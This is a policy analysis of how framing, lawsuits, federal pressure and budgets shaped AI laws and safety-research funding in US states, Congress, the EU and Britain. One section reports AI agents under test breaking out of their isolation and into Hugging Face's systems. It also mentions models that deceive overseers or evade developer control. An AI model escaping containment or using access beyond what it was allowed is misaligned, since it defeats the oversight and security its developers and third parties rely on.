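American states passed more than 250 AI laws between January 2025 and July 2026, and the European Union has had a general AI law since 2024. These laws can be used to check the second link in the claim about product regulation, between what policymakers pay attention to and what they enact. Officials also wrote a good deal about AI before they regulated it, and researchers have studied those documents to see which problems officials took seriously.

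### Ethical language and specific proposals

In *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses*, Schiff (2023) read 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the US government had collected as its key papers on AI strategy. They totalled about 2,300 pages and came mostly from the executive branch. He labelled each relevant paragraph by the problem it described, the solution it proposed and its frame (innovation, ethics or competition between countries).

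The ethics frame appeared in 57 documents and the innovation frame in 59, but ethics was the most common frame in only 12, compared with 40 for innovation. Ethical aims often appeared in introductions and mission statements but got less attention by the recommendations. Just over half of the proposed solutions involved cooperation (mostly between government and industry), research and development to spread the use of AI, better access to data, or training for technical workers.

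Research was therefore already a popular remedy, but mainly as a way to increase the benefits of AI. An advocate who asks officials for "AI research" without saying what kind may get more research with that aim.

Schiff suggests that ethical concerns became proposals more easily when officials could imagine a technical fix, as they could for privacy. On other ethical questions, the National Institute of Standards and Technology doubted in 2019 that there was a "sufficient scientific and technical basis" for standards. Agencies also kept to the tools they knew. The vehicle safety agency, for example, could address crashes of self-driving cars but not inequality. General-purpose safety research has an advantage here because an advocate can propose a specific programme and an agency to run it.

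State officials paid even less attention to the dangers this research addresses. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined the 18 reports that state AI committees had published, most of them between 2023 and 2025. It compared the risks in these reports with a catalogue of more than 700 risks from 65 research documents.

| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State reports that mention it |
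|---|---|---|
| AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones | 48% | 0% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 25% | 11% |
| Lack of transparency | 33% | 50% |
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is somewhat unfair to the committees. The catalogue covers only documents that set out to classify risks, while the committees also wrote about jobs, schools and the state's own use of AI, in as few as five pages. Even so, it is striking that none of the 18 committees mentioned AI pursuing its own goals.

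However, legislatures could still act on problems their committees had not mentioned. California and Illinois were among the 18 states, and both later passed laws on frontier models. California's law specifically covers models that evade their developers' control.

### Whose talk Congress followed

Schiff (2024), in *Framing contestation and public influence on policymakers*, tested whether members of Congress posted more about AI in weeks when the public did. He collected 4.9 million public Twitter posts with the hashtag #AI from 2017 to 2019, and 1,477 posts about AI by members of Congress, and used keywords to identify the same three frames.

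When public posts rose by one standard deviation, members of Congress posted about 1.5 more messages than their weekly average of 6.7, an increase of 22%. The increase was 20% for the economic frame, 13% for the ethical frame and 4% for the geopolitical frame. Of these three increases, only the economic one was statistically distinguishable from zero, and Schiff concluded that the public influences Congress only when it talks about AI's economic side.

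His figures don't quite support that conclusion, because the gap between 20% and 13% is well within the margin of error. They do show that Congress became interested in ethics without much prompting from Twitter users. Over the three years, the share of its AI posts about ethics rose from almost nothing to about half, while the public's share rose only from 5–6% to 8%. People who use the hashtag #AI are also probably more enthusiastic about technology than most voters, and a politician can post without supporting any bill.

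### How sponsors changed their bills to win votes

*How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) comes closer to showing how the description of a problem affects a law. It follows AI bills through hearings and votes in Idaho, Illinois and Colorado between 2019 and 2022.

The Idaho bill dealt with software that courts use to help decide whether to release defendants before trial. Supporters at first argued that the software might be racially biased, and the original bill required proof that it was not. Opponents denied the bias or called it theoretical. The Republican sponsor then focused more on secrecy, complaining that nobody could tell how the software weighed each factor. He dropped the requirement to prove the software unbiased but kept the one to open it to public inspection, and the bill passed unanimously.

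The new description came with a weaker bill, which legislators may have preferred regardless of how it was described. The American Bail Coalition was also central to drafting and amending the bill. Its members sell bail insurance and would lose customers if courts released more people without bail.

In 2021, Colorado's legislature passed a law on discrimination by insurers' algorithms. The vote split along party lines, after civil rights groups and insurers had testified on opposite sides. A year later, the legislature restricted facial recognition in schools and policing, with some Republican support. Six academics backed that bill, and the police, who use the technology, did not unite against it. Jacobson and colleagues call it *subsystem shopping* when advocates attach a new issue to whichever established policy area offers the best chance of success. AI can be treated as a matter of education,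 insurance, crime or consumer protection, so advocates have many areas to choose from.

They chose only bills that became law, so they cannot say how often a different description would have rescued a bill that failed.

They also surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, about 2% of those they contacted. Democrats and Republicans gave similar support to funding AI research and development, but Republicans were 31 percentage points less likely to favour increasing the government's own capacity and expertise in AI. If that gap persists, an advocate might have more success asking Republicans for research grants than for a larger testing body. The sample included only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, though, so the survey could easily have missed a moderate difference in support for research funding.

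### What the states enacted in 2025 and 2026

New York University's Center on Technology Policy, which counts state AI laws each year, found 159 in all of 2025 (Brennen, 2026, *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*). Most legislatures finish their sessions by July, so the fairest comparison is between the first halves of 2025 and 2026.

| New state laws | By 1 July 2025 | By 1 July 2026 |
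|---|---|---|
| AI laws | 121 | 109 |
| Data-centre laws | 27 | 28 |
| States with at least one new AI law | 39 | 29 |

Fewer states passed AI laws in 2026 than in 2025, but those that did passed an average of 3.8 each, up from 3.1.

The subjects of the laws changed more than their number. Legislators introduced more than 100 bills on *companion chatbots*, which hold personal conversations with users, and passed 14. Only California and New York had passed such laws in 2025. States also passed at least six laws restricting health insurers' use of AI, and others on professional licensing and on prices that software adjusts for each customer or moment. The number of data-centre laws barely changed, but after 15 years of mostly offering data centres tax breaks, states began to protect other electricity customers from higher bills and to control where data centres get their water.

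By contrast, Brennen describes a "near total collapse" of broad protection against algorithmic discrimination. Colorado passed the best-known such law in 2024 but scaled it back in May 2026, before it had taken full effect.

Most of these laws fit the product-regulation frame, and nearly all deal with a particular use or harm. The federal government had just given states another reason to choose these subjects, so the laws may not mean that legislators now see AI as a set of products.

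### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to form a task force to sue states over their AI laws. Under the order, states with "onerous" AI laws could also lose some federal broadband money, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order also asked officials to draft a federal law that would override state AI laws, except those on subjects including child safety and data-centre infrastructure.

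A state legislator who wanted to do something about AI in 2026 therefore had a good reason to focus on children or data centres, whatever they thought AI's main problem was. Anyone who attributes the shift to framing has to separate the effect of framing from the effect of this incentive.

The timing suggests the order was not the only cause. California and New York passed their chatbot laws before Trump signed it, and the NYU centre had already predicted that chatbots would be the busiest subject of 2026. Families had been suing chatbot companies since 2024, and their cases were widely reported.

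Subjects exempt from the order did not consistently do better than others. Child safety did, but data-centre laws hardly increased in number, though they became stricter. Consumer protection grew without a general exemption. Algorithmic discrimination did badly, and Trump had criticised Colorado's law on it in the order. Colorado rewrote that law while the Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI were suing over it, but the state's own legislators and companies had been trying to change it for two years. This pattern is consistent with the order having some influence, but the order alone does not explain it.

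The threat to broadband money also had no clear effect on which states passed AI laws. By July, states that had passed them had an average of $742 million in federal broadband funding, compared with $921 million for those that had not. This difference will reverse if California, which usually passes its laws in the autumn, joins the first group as expected, so it is weak evidence that states with more to lose were more cautious.

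### Chatbot laws and frontier-model laws

In the first half of 2026, six states under full Democratic control and eight under full Republican control passed companion-chatbot or similar laws. Most of the new chatbot laws follow those of California and New York in requiring companies to warn users that they are not talking to a person and to deal with risks such as self-harm and sexual content involving minors. The parties disagree mainly about how far to go, with Republican bills more likely to require strict age checks and parental supervision.

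AI companies have helped shape these proposals. In January 2026 OpenAI and Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, merged their rival California ballot proposals on children and AI. A company that helps write a proposal can avoid rules it finds unworkable and show that it takes children's safety seriously. Jacobson and colleagues saw a similar pattern in the earlier bills, where support for light rules may have come partly from people who hoped to prevent stricter ones.

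California, New York and Illinois also passed laws on frontier models in 2025 and 2026. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish how they assess and limit catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state. It also bars them from punishing employees who raise concerns. Developers must tell the state about catastrophic risks from models they use only inside the company, which addresses Leicht's complaint that product rules miss internal deployment. New York's RAISE Act similarly requires developers to publish safety plans and report incidents.

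Newsom signed California's chatbot law two weeks after SB 53. New York legislators also passed both a chatbot law and a law on more general AI dangers in the 2025 session. Concern about chatbots and children did not prevent legislatures from dealing with more general dangers in these two states, which were the first to act on both.

Neither kind of law provides much for research. A typical chatbot law, such as Colorado's, has no research fund. New York's RAISE Act creates an oversight office but no research programme. California's SB 53 comes closest, because it provides for a group to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster that would give researchers access to the expensive hardware that companies use to train AI. But that part of the law takes effect only if the legislature appropriates money for it, and the cluster would serve many kinds of research besides safety.

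A law that treats AI as a general danger can leave research unfunded as easily as a law about a product. SB 53 offers researchers more than the chatbot laws do, including published safety plans and incident reports to study, but these do not pay for research staff.

In Utah, Republican legislator Doug Fiefia proposed a frontier-model bill that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect employees who disclose problems. The White House opposed the bill, and he withdrew it in 2026. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that he plans to try again.

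Fiefia also thinks that states should address children's safety, deepfakes and fraud, while the federal government handles catastrophic risks that cross state lines. Many state legislators may share this view. If so, a state's many laws on specific harms reflect what its legislators think is their job, and are weak evidence of which AI risks worry them most.

### The search for a federal law

Congress had passed no general AI safety law by early December 2026, though its members had written many such bills. Some members worked on specific harms and general dangers at the same time. In September 2025, Hawley introduced his product-liability bill with Durbin and also joined the Democrat Richard Blumenthal in proposing that the Department of Energy test advanced AI systems for dangers including loss of control.

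The broadest House proposal was the draft Great American AI Act, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would have put existing federal AI programmes into law and blocked state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). A safety group objected that it did too little about the "dangers of advanced AI" (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

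The package then split along committee lines. Its research provisions went into separate bills, and its rules for developers became the FRONTIER Act. Congress also had a separate proposal to fund CAISI. The split lets the Science Committee approve a research bill while other committees argue about state laws, but research can no longer pass as part of a law that constituents are demanding.

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing new duties on AI developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. It would leave states free to protect minors, regulate companies that use AI and set rules for their own purchases. Like the executive order, it would therefore push states towards measures aimed at specific harms. On 19 November, Trahan published an outline of a version that would let stricter state laws stand, as Broadband Breakfast reported.

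#### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking abilities of its AI agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were supposed to be isolated from one another and from the internet. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, later found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part in the break-in. Unlike the chatbot cases, this failure happened during a developer's own testing and did not involve a customer using a product.

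By the autumn, leaders of AI companies were themselves saying that governments should help supervise the technology. In September, six of them signed an accord with Trump on internal and external safety audits. The accord is voluntary, and Trump has encouraged "self-policing", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals in Congress with some support from both parties, ranging from compulsory kill switches to a ban on *superintelligence*, AI that exceeds human intelligence.

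The incident probably made legislators more willing to consider strict rules, but it did not by itself put frontier models on the agenda. Obernolte and Trahan had published their draft a month earlier, and California and New York had passed their laws the previous year.

It also shows that an incident doesn't determine which remedy legislators consider. Like the Raine case, the break-in could support a call for liability, tighter security or research. It looked like an ideal argument for research, but it led many legislators to think about regulation, and the proposals that lawyers and reporters described that autumn were mostly rules.

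### After the midterm elections

In November 2026, Democrats won both chambers of Congress, with at least 259 of 435 House seats and 56 of 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They also gained six governorships, for a total of 30, so more states may pass AI laws in 2027.

In one exit poll, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote for Congress. The question combined the two subjects, so a voter who was angry about electricity bills counted the same as one who feared losing control of AI. Voters also approved more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres, which suggests that many of them were concerned about the buildings and the price of electricity. A politician could satisfy much of this demand without funding safety research or passing any law on frontier models.

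The new majority will also need Republican votes. Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that any AI law must survive a presidential veto, and Trump has opposed measures that might slow the industry. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. The need for Republican votes favours subjects on which the parties already agree, such as children's use of chatbots. Research funding is less likely to be vetoed, because a president will usually hesitate to reject a whole appropriations bill over a small item.

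Committees are also competing over who handles AI. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely next Speaker of the House, had not ruled out a special panel on AI, but Lau and colleagues cite a report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdictions. Without a panel, each committee will probably continue to treat AI as part of its usual business. A panel could hold hearings on general safety research, though it might not have the power to write a budget.

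Events can also change the agenda quickly. In November, revelations about Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, and a customer with alleged links to Chinese intelligence renewed demands for tighter export controls. Crowell & Moring expected that Congress might restrict chip exports before its new members arrived. For the following session, the firm listed data centres, frontier-model safety, cybersecurity, workers, civil rights and national security as likely subjects for legislation. It did not list research separately, though legislation on several of these subjects could include some research.

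### Europe's product law and general-purpose models

The European Union is the clearest case of a legislature that began with a product-regulation frame and had to extend it. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and modelled it on EU law for goods such as toys and machinery. Under that system, a manufacturer checks that a product meets legal requirements, usually by following technical standards, and puts a CE mark on it before selling it. The Commission sorted AI systems by *intended purpose*. It proposed to ban a few uses, such as social scoring by governments, and to impose strict duties on high-risk ones, such as screening job applicants.

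A general-purpose model did not fit rules based on intended purpose because it has no single purpose. A small company that adapted someone else's model to screen applicants would have had to meet the strict duties without being able to see how the model had been trained, while the developer, who had that information, might have had no duties at all.

EU governments began discussing provisions for general-purpose AI in late 2021. The release of ChatGPT a year later made these provisions one of the most disputed parts of the AI Act. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for the models underlying general-purpose AI, partly to protect European AI companies. Negotiators agreed on binding rules the next month.

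Under the final law, developers of general-purpose models must document how the models work and publish a summary of the training data. The law presumes that a model carries *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must also test it, reduce its most serious risks, secure it against theft and report serious incidents. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice, which lists loss of control among the risks they must assess.

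Because of the product frame, European legislators had to add rules on general dangers to a law that was not designed for them, more than two years after they had started work on it. It helped that the law was still unfinished, because they might have been reluctant to reopen it if they had passed the original proposal in 2022.

The rules for general-purpose AI began to apply in August 2025, before much of the original law. The EU postponed most of the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, partly because the technical standards companies needed were not ready. Korzekwa predicted this difficulty for laws that require companies to verify safety before anyone knows how.

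The AI Act contains no large research fund, because the EU pays for science through a separate budget. But the Commission needed tests to enforce the Act, so in 2025 it sought contractors to develop ways to evaluate risks, including loss of control. The budget was small, at about €9 million.

### How much framing explains

In 2025, California and New York were the only two states with companion-chatbot laws, by the NYU count, and also the only two with frontier-model laws. That is the opposite of the pattern to expect if harm-specific laws, such as those on chatbots, took the place of general ones. It does not show that one kind of law helps the other, because both states have large, well-staffed legislatures and many AI companies, and would probably have been early with any sort of AI law.

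In the Niskanen Center's *Making AI policy* (2025), the political scientist Chinnu Parinandi similarly argues that party politics and the capacity of state institutions shaped where earlier consumer-protection and economic-development laws on AI appeared. A part-time legislature with few staff can quickly copy another state's chatbot bill, but it would find it much harder to write rules for testing frontier models, even if every member had heard an excellent explanation of why those rules matter.

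Lobbying also affects the two subjects differently. Few companies want to argue in public against protecting children from chatbots. But Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million from technology investors and executives, chose Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's RAISE Act, as its first target in late 2025. A legislator who noticed this might have decided that a chatbot bill was safer, and that decision could be mistaken for an effect of framing when money caused it.

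Framing probably affects what a bill contains more than whether a legislature takes up AI. The Idaho sponsor changed his argument and his bill together, and European legislators spent years adjusting a law originally written around products. But lawsuits, the Hugging Face break-in and federal threats to override state laws explain much of the timing. There is also no state or country where only the description of AI changed, so the effect of framing is hard to isolate.

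## What governments have spent on AI safety research under different names

Britain and the United States each announced an AI safety institute in November 2023 and removed "safety" from its name in 2025. The institutes' budgets before and after the change are the closest thing to direct evidence on whether the way general-purpose safety research is described affects its funding.

The table lists the main amounts of public funding. It lists testing of advanced models under general-purpose work, although the institutes that do this testing spend part of their time on specific threats such as biological weapons.

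| Period | Money for | Sum | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, 2023–24 | National Science Foundation grants on safe AI systems | up to $20 million, partly from a charity | general | planned; $10.9 million awarded in 2023 |
| US, fiscal 2024, 2025 and 2026 | CAISI and its predecessor | up to $10 million a year | mostly general | appropriated |
| US, fiscal 2027 | CAISI | $27–28 million | mostly general | requested |
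| US, fiscal 2027–32 | CAISI, under the bill H.R. 9363 | $20 million a year | mostly general | not yet authorised; approved in committee |
| EU, 2025 | Contracts for evaluating general-purpose models | about €9 million | mixed | put out to tender |
| UK, 2025–26 | Alignment Project grants | £27 million, partly from companies and charities | general | committed |
| UK, 2026 Budget | AISI | £120 million | mostly general | announced |
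| UK, 2026 Budget | Biosecurity | £165 million | harm-specific | announced |
| UK, 2026 Budget | Cyber defence | £130 million | harm-specific | announced |

Congress has not provided the larger American sums for CAISI.

### The American institute's new name and old budget

The Biden administration placed the US AI Safety Institute in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurements and technical standards. The institute's job was to write guidelines, test advanced models and support research on making them safe. In 2024 it signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test their models before release.

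In June 2025 President Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). CAISI kept the voluntary testing agreements, but Lutnick told it to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. He also wanted it to assess foreign models and help American companies resist burdensome foreign rules.

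This mission is closer to a list of named harms than the old one was. A CAISI scientist who wants to study whether future models might deceive their overseers could find it hard to call that risk demonstrable. The centre's work may have changed less than its mission. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* cites two people familiar with the centre who say it still tests and researches frontier models as before. Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, is still its head of AI safety.

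CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Congress set both earlier budgets when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute.

The $10 million is a maximum, so NIST could have given CAISI less without defying Congress. In the statement that accompanied the 2026 appropriations, quoted by Federal Budget IQ, Congress told NIST to spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement but "up to" $10 million of it through CAISI.

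CAISI has also received some money outside its yearly appropriations. Transformer puts CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, including half of a two-year, $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which the government normally uses to upgrade its computer systems.

Three identical appropriations are some evidence that the word "safety" mattered little to Congress, but the budget alone can't rule out that the new name saved the institute. Many of Trump's allies associated AI safety with censorship and excessive regulation, and a Republican Congress might have cut the institute if it had kept the old name.

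The same $10 million could also contribute much less to general research than it used to. Transformer reports that in June 2026 the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models, and scientists elsewhere cannot build on unpublished tests. In April, the White House had removed CAISI's new leader, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started.

### The request for fiscal 2027

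In April 2026 the administration asked Congress to increase CAISI's budget to more than two and a half times its size. Official documents give slightly different totals. *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026), a House Science Committee hearing briefing, says an extra $16.05 million would bring CAISI to $27 million. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) gives an increase from $11 million to $28 million. The larger figure seems to include a routine adjustment of about $0.95 million, mainly for inflation, which probably explains the difference. Both totals start from about $11 million, a little more than Congress's $10 million.

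About $11 million of the increase would pay CAISI to evaluate American and foreign systems for their abilities, weaknesses and threats to national security. Another $5 million would pay to research and publish evaluations of frontier models and to promote AI that "protects free speech and American values", as the House Science Committee quotes the request. Two months after the request, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments, which is inconsistent with funding it to publish evaluations. The request would also pay for 34 new staff positions.

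This is a strong example of general testing benefiting from a frame that has little to do with safety. NIST justified the increase as a way to speed up innovation, spread American AI abroad and secure "technological and marketplace dominance over foreign competitors". That same spring, a group of House members made a similar argument in *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), urging the appropriations committee to fund work on interpretability (finding out how a model reaches its outputs), testing and security to preserve the country's lead in AI.

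But the frame cannot be the whole explanation. NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission* describes AI, quantum science and biotechnology as priorities and says that the budget protects investments in all three, but the sums are inconsistent with that claim.

| NIST programme | Fiscal 2026 | Requested for 2027 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, including CAISI | $56.0 million | $73.0 million | up 30% |
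| Quantum science | $90.0 million | $62.0 million | down 31% |
| Biotechnology and biomanufacturing | $57.4 million | $38.0 million | down 34% |
| Fundamental and applied metrology (the science of measurement) | $253.1 million | $204.5 million | down 19% |

The administration had other reasons to favour AI, and a technology described as essential to American leadership still lost a third of its funding. An official who read only the introduction would expect the three technologies to do equally well.

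Metrology, the most general research NIST does, would take the largest cut in dollars of any NIST research programme. The proposed cuts to NIST's research programmes total $145 million and the new money for AI is only $16 million, so a shift to AI testing could account for at most about a ninth of the cuts.

### Congress and the stopgap law

Neither chamber has followed the request closely. The House version would provide $725 million for NIST's laboratory programmes, slightly less than Trump requested and, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats, $119 million below the 2026 level. The Senate's proposal is more generous to science and includes $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole, but the Senate Appropriations Committee Republicans' summary, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, does not single out CAISI. The Senate committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce,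 Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* presents AI research as a way "to enhance American competitiveness", much as the administration does.

None of this has become law. On 2 September, Trump signed a temporary spending measure that runs until 11 December, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits*. By 30 November, the House had passed three of the twelve regular spending bills and the Senate had passed none. The temporary measure was still in force on 3 December, according to The Rio Times' *Outgoing US Congress Faces Dec. 11 Shutdown* (2026).

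CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown* predicts another temporary measure, which would keep agencies at roughly their current funding. The White House has suggested one that lasts until 31 March. That would keep CAISI at the old rate for half of fiscal 2027, far more because of a dispute over the war in Iran than because of anyone's view of AI.

### Why H.R. 9363 stops at $20 million

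H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would establish CAISI in law and rename it again as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports. It would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. If Congress appropriated the full amount, the six-year total would be $120 million, less than the £120 million that Britain announced for AISI in a single Budget.

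Its sponsor, Republican Jay Obernolte, thinks $20 million is too little. He offered an amendment to raise the figure to $100 million a year, then withdrew it, saying nobody could yet know how much CAISI needed. The committee's chairman also favoured a higher figure, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, said she would have supported the amendment.

Transformer's sources give a more procedural reason. They say a House rule bars a newly introduced bill from giving an agency more than a ceiling set by the House Appropriations Committee, and that CAISI's ceiling was $20 million. Unlike Roll Call, they say the amendments were never formally introduced. Their explanation fits a remark by the chairman, who did not want to authorise CAISI in a way that might delay the bill later.

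The episode is useful evidence about displacement because the people involved explained what limited the funding. Leading members of both parties wanted more money for general testing. They said they stopped at $20 million because of a spending ceiling and uncertainty about CAISI's needs, and nobody mentioned chatbots, children or product liability. The Senate Judiciary Committee had approved its bill on AI companions for minors eight weeks earlier, also unanimously, so committees in the two chambers were able to act on both subjects.

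More money would not solve all of CAISI's problems. At a hearing in July, the day after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, Obernolte asked Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, whether CAISI had enough money. Kratsios agreed that it could use more, but stressed how hard it is to recruit testers who could earn far more at a company. FedScoop quotes Obernolte's estimate that CAISI will need "closer to $100 million a year". An institute with a tenth of that budget could not spend the full amount well in the first year, especially if officials limit how many experts it may hire. Obernolte proposed an amendment to remove such a limit from his bill, but withdrew that amendment too.

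### Research at universities

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which provides most federal funding for computer science research at universities, started a small AI safety programme called *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems* in 2023. NSF sought research on how to design AI systems with strong evidence that they would be safe, including in situations their designers had not foreseen. It planned to spend up to $20 million over two years, partly with money from the charity Open Philanthropy, and awarded $10.9 million in the first year. The programme is probably the clearest American example of public money for general-purpose safety research that was openly called safety research.

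The Trump administration also proposed such research under another name. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 noted that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes it hard to rely on AI in defence and other work where lives are at stake. The plan recommended a programme on interpretability, control and robustness (the ability to withstand unusual inputs and deliberate attacks), led by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with CAISI and NSF. Much of this overlaps with the concerns of researchers who study why models deceive their testers.

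The plan did not specify an amount for the programme, and the next budget request was for something narrower. The House Science Committee's description of CAISI's proposed $16 million includes evaluations but does not mention interpretability or control. DARPA already funds research on making AI more robust and may expand it using its existing budget, without asking Congress for a separate item.

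The administration also proposed large cuts to science overall, including a 57% cut to NSF for fiscal 2026. FedScoop's *House, Senate lawmakers ignore requested Trump cuts at key science agencies* reports that Congress instead gave NSF $8.8 billion, slightly less than the previous year's $9.1 billion. Congress also rejected a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee.

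For 2027, the administration requested $4.0 billion for NSF, $4.8 billion less than in 2026. The proposed cut is about 280 times the increase the administration wanted for AI at NIST. The House bill would cut NSF to $7 billion, according to the newsletter *FY27 House Appropriations Move Forward With Cuts to Science and Foreign Assistance*, and the Senate bill would keep it at $8.8 billion.

These disputes could easily produce a false finding of displacement. If NSF spread the House's 20% cut evenly across fields in a year when states passed dozens of chatbot laws, a critic of those laws could chart them against the fall in safety grants and conclude that they had displaced the funding, even though physics and geology would have lost the same percentage.

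The figure usually given for NIST's cut also overstates the pressure on its scientists. The requested budget is 54% below the 2026 level, but two-thirds of that reduction comes from removing one-time projects that individual members of Congress had added, many of them construction projects outside NIST. Excluding those projects, NIST's budget would fall by 28%, which is still a severe cut.

### Britain's move from safety to security

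In April 2023, the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced AI, which became the AI Safety Institute that November. The institute tested frontier models and did its own research, and in 2024 it began offering up to £8.5 million in grants for work on protecting society from dangers such as deepfakes and cyberattacks.

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, renamed the UK's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025. He said it would concentrate on the most serious risks, including weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute set up a team with the Home Office to study how criminals use AI, for example to commit fraud or make images of child abuse. The new remit therefore dropped some present harms and added others that the police deal with.

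AISI did more work on alignment after the government stopped calling the institute's work "safety", and it made its largest set of grants for general research in this period. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for outside researchers who study how to keep advanced systems under human control and acting as intended. By February 2026 further partners, including OpenAI, had brought the fund to £27 million. Companies and charities supplied part of this, so it isn't all British public money.

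The name change probably did not cause the increase. AISI was already hiring alignment researchers before 2025, and its partners had their own reasons to contribute. The British case still shows that a security frame can leave room for fundamental research. The American frame of national dominance has so far led only to a request for more evaluation funding.

### What was in the British Budget of autumn 2026

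On 24 October 2026, the week before the Budget, the government announced its largest package for AI security so far in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). It had four main parts:

- £165 million for biosecurity. Of this, £100 million is for a laboratory that will use AI to detect and track biological threats, and £65 million is for surveillance, medicines and vaccines.
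- £120 million for AISI, to test new systems, study their risks and develop technical standards.
- £70 million for a centre that will use AI to find weaknesses in the computer systems of essential services.
- £60 million for a "National Cyber Shield", in which AI agents help to defend against attacks.

techUK's *Budget Bytes* (2026), an analysis by a trade association for technology companies, lists the same four sums, which add up to £415 million, within an AI package of more than £700 million. Some reports also mentioned a £40 million unit to deal with rogue AI agents. Neither HM Treasury's list nor techUK's has a separate item of that kind, so it may be part of one of the larger sums.

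How much the new £120 million would add to AISI's yearly budget depends on the period it covers, which HM Treasury does not give. It does give a period for some other items, such as £23 million "over the next three years" for an institute on the economics of AI. AISI has said its yearly budget is about £66 million. If the new money covers a single year, that budget would nearly triple to £186 million. Over three years, it would add £40 million a year (61%), and over four years, £30 million a year (45%).

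HM Treasury calls the £120 million "additional", and techUK says the Budget provides new money for AI security and cyber defence. techUK isn't neutral, since it had asked for an increase for AISI and welcomed the one it got. But it also complains that the government repackaged existing money for quantum technology in the same Budget, which makes its judgement on AISI more credible.

techUK lobbied for a larger AISI, even though its members include companies whose models the institute might test. It would probably not lobby for strict liability. This contrast supports the suggestion that research budgets are easier to win than regulation, at least while AISI has no power to stop a company from releasing a model.

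### Why 29% does not measure displacement

AISI's £120 million is 29% of the £415 million, and the other 71% went to harm-specific programmes. This split does not show what AISI would have received without those programmes, so it cannot establish that they reduced funding for general research, as a critic might argue. HIV's share of health aid has the same limitation.

The displacement rate can't be calculated without knowing how much AISI would have received without the three harm-specific items, which total £295 million. If AISI would have received £150 million, the items displaced £30 million, a rate of about 0.1. If it would have received the same £120 million anyway, the rate is zero. If ministers would have given it only £60 million, and added the rest because security had become the theme of the Budget, the rate is about −0.2. AISI's share of the combined funding is 29% in all three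 cases.

The last case is at least plausible. John Healey, the Chancellor, had previously been defence secretary, and in the announcement he and his colleagues presented AISI, biosecurity and cyber defence together as protection for the country. A testing institute may well get more funding as part of a popular security package than it would by itself. But the Treasury had limited money, and the officials who designed a £100 million biosecurity laboratory could have proposed a larger AISI instead. No published document shows which alternatives ministers considered.

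The share also depends on what counts as AI security. The biosecurity laboratory will use AI to find dangerous microbes, and both cyber programmes will use it to protect computers. These are sensible defences against people who misuse AI, and the biological ones would also help in a natural epidemic. But very little of this work will help scientists understand or control an advanced model. Under a strict test like the one Maynard applied to nanotechnology, most of the £295 million is not AI safety research, and AISI receives nearly all of the rest.

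OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the biosecurity programme up to £200 million in free use of their models. Counting that as funding lowers AISI's share to about 20%. But the free use is not public money, and it costs the companies less than its stated value if the computers would otherwise be idle.

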